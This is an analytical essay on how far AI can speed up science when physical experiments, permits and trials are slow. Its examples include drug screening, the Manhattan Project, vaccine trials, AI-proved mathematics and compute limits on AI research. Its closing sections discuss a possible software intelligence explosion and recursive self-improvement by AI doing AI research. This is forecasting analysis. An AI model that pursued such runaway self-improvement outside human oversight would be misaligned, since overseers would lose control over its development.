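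Predicted materials are harder to judge. In 2023, Google DeepMind used its GNoME model to propose new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Its developers found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. This is good evidence that the predictions have some value, but it doesn't give a success rate, because hardly anyone has tried to make the rest.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues concluded that about two thirds of its claimed successes were probably known materials in which the atoms are mixed up at random. The predictions had assumed an ordered arrangement, with each element in its own place. That ordered arrangement can have the lowest calculated energy at absolute zero, while a hot furnace produces the disordered version. If Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues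 are right, the robots were testing predictions that left out this disorder, and more predictions of the same kind would not have helped.

### What an imperfect prediction is worth

Few predictors are perfect or useless, so it helps to know how useful a mediocre one is. Scannell and Bosley calculated this for drug research, where researchers screen many molecules with cheap tests and send a few to expensive ones. They measure a cheap test's predictive validity by the correlation, ρ (rho), between its ranking of the candidates and their ranking in real use. A ρ of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means the test is useless.

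In their model both the predicted quality Y and the true quality R follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in units of one standard deviation around an average of 0. The two are related by

R = ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is everything about the candidate that the prediction misses. Choosing the candidate with the highest Y tells the researcher nothing about its Z, which averages 0. The expected true quality of the top choice is therefore

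ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates m is about 2.51, for 10,000 it is 3.85 and for a million it is 4.86.

| Number of candidates | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 | 4.86 |

A predictor with ρ = 0.8 and 100 candidates gives 2.01, slightly better than one with ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, which gives 1.93. The weaker predictor would need about 20,000 candidates to catch up, 200 times as many as the better one. With 10,000 candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening about thirty times as many. Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern in the share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good. Over much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 helps more than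 screening ten times as many candidates.

The table also shows how much a top score can overstate true quality. With ρ = 0.5, the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an average predicted score of 3.85 and an average true quality of half that. People who take top scores at face value will be disappointed repeatedly, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Adding screening steps is a poor way to make up for weak tests. Scannell and Bosley compared three screening procedures, assuming that a tenth of the candidates are good and that each step would pass a tenth of them. One step with ρ = 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two steps with ρ = 0.7 need 33, and three steps with ρ = 0.6 need 70, because every step also rejects some good candidates. A second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those that pass, if it correlates closely with the first test but only weakly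 with reality. The same should be true of two simulations that share an assumption.

A few physical tests help much more. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidates and a predictor with ρ = 0.5. If it takes the top-ranked candidate without testing, the expected quality is 1.93. If it tests the top ten accurately and keeps the best, the expected quality is about 3.0. Testing ten candidates picked at random would give only 1.54. Even a mediocre predictor is therefore well worth having, provided people test the candidates it ranks highest.

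### Why better screening did not make drugs cheaper

Scannell and Bosley developed the model to explain why new drugs kept getting more expensive to develop while the tools for finding them improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

They suggest that the average ρ of the tests in use has fallen. A highly predictive test soon leads to good drugs, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease. Researchers then move on to diseases with worse tests. In the model, a modest fall in ρ can cancel out a huge gain in speed. This hypothesis is plausible and explains why faster screening might achieve so little, but it isn't proven. Drug developers never measure most of these correlations directly, so nobody knows how far ρ fell. Tougher regulation and competition from good existing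 drugs may also have raised the cost.

Measuring ρ takes many physical tests. The typical error of a measured correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√N, where N is the number of candidates with both a prediction and a true result. To establish that ρ is 0.5, give or take 0.1, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 216 candidates. Testing that many may take a few weeks if the simulation is of a small part. For a drug, it would mean following 216 molecules through to results in patients, including many that looked bad from the start. If a company tests only the molecules with the best predicted scores, those scores will all be similar, and the measured correlation will usually be too low.

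Even a well-measured ρ may not hold, because a more capable computing system would search further from familiar designs, where the predictor has few examples to draw on. The laboratory then has to make and test some of the unfamiliar candidates to find out whether the ranking still predicts how they perform.

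## How long materials, equipment and fixed-duration tests take

Getting results from a physical test can take days or decades, depending on whether the materials and equipment exist and how long the test has to run. Physics and biology determine part of that time, and much of the rest is spent waiting for money, permits or other people.

### Uranium and plutonium

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, has a reputation as a triumph of physics, but most of its money went on two metals. A bomb needed either plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, or uranium with far more of its rare light form, uranium-235, than the natural metal contains. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the spending up to the end of 1945, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson:

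| Part of the project | Cost, millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, the design laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | 64 | 3% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost 21 times as much as Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that industry mattered more than physics in Germany's failure to build a bomb, too. German scientists were not very far behind, but Germany never came close to producing the materials for one on an industrial scale.

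If designing the bombs had cost nothing, the project would therefore have saved about 4% of its money. Better thinking could have saved more at the enrichment plants. The project built several, using different methods, because nobody knew which would work in time. The electromagnetic plant took 25% of the budget, and most of the plant closed soon after the war because another method was cheaper. During the war, though, the plants worked in sequence, each enriching the uranium further, so a planner with perfect foresight might still have built more than one.

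Costs are also a poor guide to time. The uranium bomb was ready in early May 1945 except for its uranium, and Los Alamos finished the last uranium part on 24 July, so a faster design would not have made the bomb ready any sooner. The plutonium bomb is less clear, because its design had to change. In spring 1944 physicists found that the first plutonium samples from a reactor gave off too many neutrons for the simple design they had planned, and they needed another year to develop a harder one. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945, so even instant design could have brought that bomb forward by only a few months at most.

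### A collider and a chip factory

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took 24 years from the first workshop on its design to its first beam. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, took about four and a half years from announcing its first factory in Arizona to producing chips there in volume.

| | Large Hadron Collider | TSMC's first Arizona factory |
|---|---|---|
| Planning made public | March 1984 | May 2020 |
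| Approval or start of building | Approval in December 1994 | Building from April 2021 |
| Operation | First beam in September 2008 | Volume production in late 2024 |
| Time before approval or building | 10 years 9 months | 11 months |
| Time after that | 13 years 9 months | About 3 years 8 months |

Persuading governments to pay for the collider took much of its first decade. The engineers also had to wait for the tunnel, where an older collider ran until November 2000. In 2004 they found defects in the pipeline that was to carry liquid helium around the ring, and repairing it delayed the magnets that had to be installed after it.

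One delay came from a design error. In 2007 a set of magnets broke loose during a pressure test because their designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, which four engineering reviews also missed. A good computing system would probably have caught the mistake, and many construction projects must contain others like it. Such a system might not have prevented the next failure, nine days after the first beam, when an adequately designed but badly made electrical joint between two magnets led to 14 months of repairs.

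In Arizona, permits and labour were larger problems. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that every step needed a permit and that building took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The company spent $35 million working out about 18,000 rules with the authorities. In 2023 it announced a one-year delay because it lacked workers skilled enough to install the equipment, but production started close to the original date. TSMC's first factory in Japan went from announcement to volume production in about three years, with builders working around the clock. That factory makes older kinds of chip, so the comparison is rough.

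Both projects also depended on specialised suppliers. The most advanced chip factories, for instance, need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and a customer may wait a year or more for one. If every customer wants more machines at once, paying more can't shorten that wait much, because ASML's suppliers would have to expand too.

A planner who foresaw all these problems could order parts and apply for permits earlier. The concrete would still need time to set, but setting accounts for very little of the 24 years.

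### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus around 11 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled the design of a vaccine. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 340 days later. Designing it instantly would have saved two days, or about 0.6% of the time from sequence to authorisation.

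The design took only two days because it relied on years of earlier work. Researchers studying related viruses had already learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna had also spent a decade developing vaccines made of messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. This shows how earlier knowledge reduces the number of trials, but the two days understate how much thinking a new vaccine needs.

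| Stage | Began | People |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 16 March | 45 at first |
| Phase 2 | 29 May | 600 |
| Phase 3 | 27 July | About 30,000 |
| First Phase 3 results | 16 November | |

Companies usually finish one trial phase, study the results, raise money and then prepare the next. Moderna prepared the later phases while the earlier ones were still running, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. Moderna also started making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. By August the US government had committed about $2.5 billion to developing the vaccine and buying doses, money that would have bought little if the vaccine had failed. The government took similar risks on other vaccines, and one of them, from Sanofi and GSK, needed a new formulation after giving weak results in older people.

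Nobody could speed up the immune response. Participants got two doses four weeks apart, and the trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. Regulators also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after that dose. The gap between doses and the follow-up took about three months in total, so most of the 340 days went to other things, such as manufacturing, the earlier phases and recruiting volunteers.

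### The usual path of a drug

Most drugs take far longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, published average times and success rates for drugs in human trials between 2011 and 2020. The figure in the first row is a common estimate from elsewhere.

| Stage | Main purpose | Average time | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a molecule that seems worth trying in people | 5 to 6 years | |
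| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that it works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a larger group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Let regulators examine the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

The human stages add up to 10.5 years, so a 16-year project would become about 1.5 times faster if discovery and animal tests took no time. The success rates leave more room for improvement. Their product is 7.9%, so companies start human trials of about 13 drugs for each one that regulators approve. Doubling the success rate of Phase 2 would reduce that number to about six, but no individual drug would arrive sooner.

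### AI-designed drugs

AI has already shortened drug discovery. Exscientia, a British company, and its Japanese partner took less than a year to find a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which they said normally takes four and a half years. The drug entered human trials in 2020, but the partner dropped it after Phase 1. In 2023 a skin cream from BenevolentAI, another British company, proved safe in Phase 2 but did not relieve patients' eczema.

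Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase 2. With ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the count doesn't show whether AI improves on the usual 29%. The pattern makes sense, though, because Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves as intended, which designers can control fairly well. In Phase 2, the molecule also has to act on something that matters in the disease. In December 2025, Takeda reported successful Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug developed with a large contribution from computer simulation.

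Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib has been the main test of AI that chooses the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within three to five years of diagnosis. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* attributes both the choice of target and the drug's design entirely to AI.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a molecule begins | 2019 |
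| Company chooses a candidate | February 2021 |
| First dose in a person | November 2021 |
| Phase 2 begins in China | April 2023 |
| Journal publishes the Phase 2 results | June 2025 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 |

When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well. The whole process would then take ten or eleven years, including about 18 months to choose the molecule.

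The Phase 2 results were encouraging but uncertain. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. Each group had fewer than 20 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the placebo group's margin of error as a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. The investigators asked for longer and larger trials.

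The Phase 3 trial has about 320 patients and lasts 52 weeks. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico decided to go straight to Phase 3 in China without first running a larger Phase 2 trial. Skipping that stage saves time, as Moderna's overlapping phases did, but carries a similar risk, since Insilico may spend a year and a great deal of money testing a drug that the skipped trial would have ruled out.

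### Tests and queues

Patients in rentosertib's Phase 2 trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but more than two years passed between the start of the trial and publication. It took another 15 months for the first Phase 3 patient to receive a dose, longer than each patient will spend in Phase 3. So the time biology requires is a fairly small part of the time drug development takes.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists what takes up the rest of the time in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Laboratories wait for ethics approval, agreements between universities, instruments and their turn at shared facilities. Researchers may spend many months breeding mice with the right genes, and then have to let them age. He thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

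Breeding mice is slow because mice need time to grow, but awarding grants is slow mostly because people have to read the applications and agree. Reading applications, drafting contracts and checking safety plans are reasoning tasks, and a better computing system could do much of that work within hours. Whether it does depends on what institutions allow. Blekhman's remedies imply this too, since he wants funders and universities to decide faster.

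Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory rather than the AI. That seems right, and it shows that many of the delays he lists are avoidable. A day is long enough to see a drug's effect on cells or its short-term effect on a mouse, but too short to see whether it prevents a disease of old age.

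Estimates of AI's effect on a whole field depend on which delays the estimator treats as fixed. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which by Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.4. He calls the analysis simplistic. If AI could also halve the time taken by the remaining 70%, for example by preparing safety evidence and orders for parts earlier, the limit would be about 2.9.

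### Surrogate measures

When the test itself is the slow part, researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign of the result they care about, which doctors call a surrogate measure. Trials of drugs for lung scarring usually measure how much air patients can breathe out, because waiting to see whether the drug helps them live longer would take years. Regulators approve HIV drugs largely on the amount of virus in patients' blood after some months, without waiting to see who develops AIDS.

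A surrogate can also be badly wrong. After a heart attack, people with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. But in a large American trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died over about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

The irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. For a surrogate to replace the real outcome, a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome. Checking this takes several completed long trials, preferably of different treatments. A computing system could search old trials for better surrogates in an afternoon, but for a new disease, or a drug that works in an unfamiliar way, there may be no relevant trials to search.

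### Larger samples

The length of some tests depends on how long it takes for enough events to occur. Moderna's first Phase 3 results were based on 95 cases of COVID-19, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. Both groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 5/90, or 94%, of cases.

Suppose 3 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill each month. A placebo group of 15,000 then produces 90 cases in two months, while a group of 1,500 would need 20 months. A group ten times larger cuts the wait to a tenth if the infection rate stays the same. A severe outbreak also shortens the trial, by raising the infection rate.

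Larger samples help less when an effect builds up slowly. If a drug slows the loss of lung capacity at a steady rate, the difference between the groups after three months is a quarter of the difference after a year. Amodei's point that a trial's size depends on the square of the effect applies here too:

patients needed ∝ 1 / (duration)²

If patients' results still vary by the same amount, a one-year trial with 320 patients, like rentosertib's, would therefore need about 5,120 to detect the same drug's effect in three months. Patients are hard to find, particularly for a rare disease. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI could make this worse by designing treatments for ever narrower groups. If a drug suits only one patient in ten, the same hospitals will take about ten times as long to recruit enough suitable patients.

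A large sample also can't reveal a problem that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Engineers who run 8,760 new pumps for an hour each collect a year of running time in total, but they can't find out whether the bearings wear out after six months. Similarly, if a drug damages the liver only after two years of use, a shorter trial will miss the damage however many patients it enrolls.

### Accelerated ageing

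Engineers have another option for slow decay, which is to make it happen faster. Many of the processes that wear out electronics are chemical, and heat speeds them up. The Arrhenius formula, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the factor:

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

E is again the energy barrier, which engineers call the activation energy. T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

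Take a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, test it at 125 °C, and suppose its failure process has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. The calculation is

1. E/k = 0.7 / (8.617 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 8,123
2. 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 ≈ 0.000536
3. 8,123 × 0.000536 ≈ 4.35
4. e^4.35 ≈ 78

A test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, then stands in for nearly nine years of normal use.

The result depends heavily on E. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22, and the same test represents about two and a half years of use. If E is 1.0 electronvolt, the factor is about 500, and the test represents about 57 years. Engineers estimate E by testing batches at two or more high temperatures and comparing how long they last. For example, if the parts last 3.3 times as long at 125 °C as at 150 °C, E is about 0.7 electronvolts.

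The formula also assumes that the same process causes failure at both temperatures. For example, corrosion with an activation energy of 0.7 might destroy a part after 1,000 hours at 125 °C. A crack with an activation energy of 0.3 would have destroyed it after 2,000 hours, but the engineers never see the crack because corrosion comes first. They predict a life of nearly nine years at 55 °C. But cooling slows the crack by a factor of only 6.5, so in normal use the part breaks after about 13,000 hours, or a year and a half.

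Better reasoning might suggest looking for the crack, or running some parts at 80 °C for longer to see whether they fail in the same way. Drug makers similarly store medicines in warm, humid chambers for six months to estimate how long they last, then check the estimate against samples kept at normal temperature for the full shelf life. Researchers can't use heat to speed up a patient's disease, because it would seriously harm the patient. The nearest substitute is an animal that ages quickly, such as a mouse, which is another surrogate.

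### What scientists say about their backlog

If scientists produce ideas faster but test them no faster, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

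Roughly three quarters said that AI saved them time. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) makes clear that the study's headline figure of nearly seven hours a week is the average for that group. If AI made no difference to the others' time, the average for everyone is closer to five hours. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

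About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common main constraint, but only 24% of the scientists named them, and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). This suggests that laboratory work is not yet the main limit everywhere.

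A growing backlog can even be a good sign, because a laboratory that can tell which ideas are promising does better with more to choose from, even though more go untested. *AI in Science: Early Insights* did not measure how good the waiting hypotheses were. Codreanu's impression, shared with Annelies Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), was that many were worth considering.

A survey like this can show what scientists in different fields believe about their own work, but not whether AI caused the backlogs, because a shortage of money or technicians would also lengthen them and there was no comparison group without AI. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. To find out whether AI leads to more discoveries, researchers would have to give it to a random selection of laboratories and not to others, then count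 the results that held up, which would take years in fields with slow experiments.

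## Fields where the test is itself a computation

Mathematicians, programmers and AI researchers can try, adjust and test most of their ideas on computers, without a laboratory. This makes their fields a useful comparison. If better thinking speeds up these fields far more than it speeds up chemistry or medicine, slow physical tests may be the reason.

### How a computer tests a proof

A proof passes its test if every step follows from the steps before it. Mathematicians used to check this by reading, which could take months for a long proof. A proof checker does it by machine. One widely used checker is Lean, a language in which people can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. A trial goes like this:

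1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib where they exist.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules.
4. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, or 2(m + n), which is even because m + n is a whole number. To prove this in Lean, the author has to name m + n as the number whose double is the sum, and justify factoring out the 2. If the author names m + n + 1 by mistake, Lean reports an error almost immediately.

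Bosch's steel tubes took 80 hours to burst, and he then had to find out why. A program that writes proofs can correct the faulty step and try again within seconds. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI gave its AI agents the proof assistant Lean so they could check their work as they went.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If someone carelessly writes that every even number above 10 and below 4 is the sum of two primes, the statement is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. A person still has to read the statement, but that may take only minutes even if the proof is enormous.

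Somebody also has to write the formal statement. Left to Solve, a website that offers open problems to anyone's AI agent, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 are already stated in Lean, according to its summary. AI is speeding up this translation too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs was changing the field.

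For some problems, a short program is enough to test a proposed answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen because their answers can be checked this way. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s. Multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results must give zero. There are about 10^134,000 ways to fill the grid, but checking one takes 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

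### The pace in mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

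The model got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried, close to the 7.9% of drugs that make it from their first human trial to approval. But a failed drug can take years and many millions of dollars, while an average result in this collection took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000. One copy of the model would have needed 500 days for all 4,000 attempts, but the problems were separate, so many copies could work at once.

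One of the papers was about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians had never proved that a band of fixed width at the strip's edges contains no zeros. The model proved this for the outer eighth on each side, in a 199-page proof that took far more than three hours of computing. The theorem's statement in Lean is only nine lines long.

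About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis using internal versions of Claude, the company's AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

djbinder reports that it was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months. About a year and a half earlier, in the middle of 2025, the big news had been that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students whose problems already had known solutions.

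Many of the problems in OpenAI's collection were important. Leech and colleagues report that its apparent proofs cover 90 problems (18%) on a list of the top 500 in mathematics, though AI systems drew up the list. Only 78 of the model's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, where a single case is enough to settle the question.

In these counts, the Riemann hypothesis has the same weight as any other problem, and AI systems may rank problems differently from mathematicians. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. The counts also cover only a few months, and the pace may not last. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warns that people are using up the good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, but he compares most of them to seawater in a country short of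 drinking water.

### Record networks

The degree–diameter problem is a narrower example, with a detailed log of its records. It asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most d links and no two points are more than k steps apart. There can't be more than

1 + d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(k − 1)

because each point has at most d neighbours, and each of those leads to at most d − 1 new points. For d = 3 and k = 2, the limit is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and a network of ten points reaches it. For most other combinations nobody knows the largest possible network, so enthusiasts keep a table of the best found so far. To test a candidate, a computer starts at each point in turn and counts the steps to all the others.

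DeBardeleben counted the record replacements that the table's update log lists individually. In 2026, up to 7 October, 192 replacements affected 80 of the table's 126 entries. At least 112 of them must have replaced records set earlier that year, so people were beating, and perhaps building on, one another's results within months.

The log leaves out some older changes, which makes earlier years look quieter than they were, and DeBardeleben excluded undated changes. The burst coincided with new AI systems, but the log doesn't prove that AI caused it. A replacement counts the same whether the new network is larger by one point or by a thousand.

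AI systems can do this kind of search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model changes a program, another program scores the result, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. A method from 1969 takes 49, and nobody had improved on it for such grids in 56 years.

### Software has weaker tests

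Like chip designers, programmers usually test their work on only a sample of possible inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. The tests themselves may also be wrong, in which case a faulty program can pass them.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using AI agents to update old scientific programs. The agents could do this and make the programs faster, but much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results, and the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right. A fast test therefore helps less when someone has to keep checking that it tests the right thing.

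### How often AI agents succeed at AI research

AI research also happens on computers. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, writes the code, trains a model with it and measures the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

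| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

| Task | 1 August to 18 October |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents themselves.

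These rates still leave plenty for people to do. If a project needs five tasks in a row, an agent with a 46% chance of finishing each one will complete all five only 2% of the time. With a 79% chance, it will complete them 31% of the time. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

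The same report puts the agents' work in mid-August at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Experiments that need power stations

Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment in AI free. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

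operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments it learns from. A small model with a billion values and 20 billion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second needs three and a half days for that, and 100 such chips need less than an hour.

With 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion fragments, the same chip would need 47 years, and a thousand chips would need 17 days. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, the experiment uses about 400 megawatt-hours, roughly what 40 American homes use in a year. The chips come from factories that take years to build, like TSMC's in Arizona.

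Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first. This works as long as the ideas that do best on small models also do best on large ones. Scannell and Bosley studied this property, called predictive validity, in drug research.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. In the November report's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

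### The dispute over computing power

If AI takes over AI research, each improvement could help produce the next one, and progress could keep accelerating without new chips. The main objection is that experiments need computing power, so a fixed supply would eventually slow progress. Tom Davidson replies to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

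He uses the same kind of formula as Benjamin Jones. If thinking increases L-fold, the supply of computing power stays the same, and the two count equally, then

speed of progress = (0.5 × L^θ + 0.5)^(1/θ)

where θ again measures the strength of the bottleneck, and σ is the elasticity of substitution that goes with it.

| θ | σ | 1,000 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
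| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI had argued for a value near −0.4, based on a study of American factories that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as now, and any acceleration would soon fade. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

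Davidson thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0. Across that range, a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 32, so the bottleneck matters only moderately. A millionfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 24 to 1,000, so the exact value matters much more. This is why he expects a shortage of computing power to have its main effect late.

Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and they can run more of them even with a fixed number of chips. An algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the computing power lets them run twice as many. The largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so experiments close to their size have become rarer over the past ten years. Davidson sees no sign that this slowed progress in algorithms, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that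 size matter.

He also objects to using estimates from factories. The ratio of labour to capital in the factory data typically varies by about a factor of two, while he is asking about increases of a thousandfold or more. The studies also count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't show that the value is close to zero. He bases that partly on his judgement that a ceiling below ten is implausible, which he reached by thinking through what very capable researchers could do and talking to people in the field. AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it between the researchers' thinking and their experiments.

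Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could, within a year, have the same effect as a hundred-thousandfold increase in the computing power used to train models.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The newest evidence is a study of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

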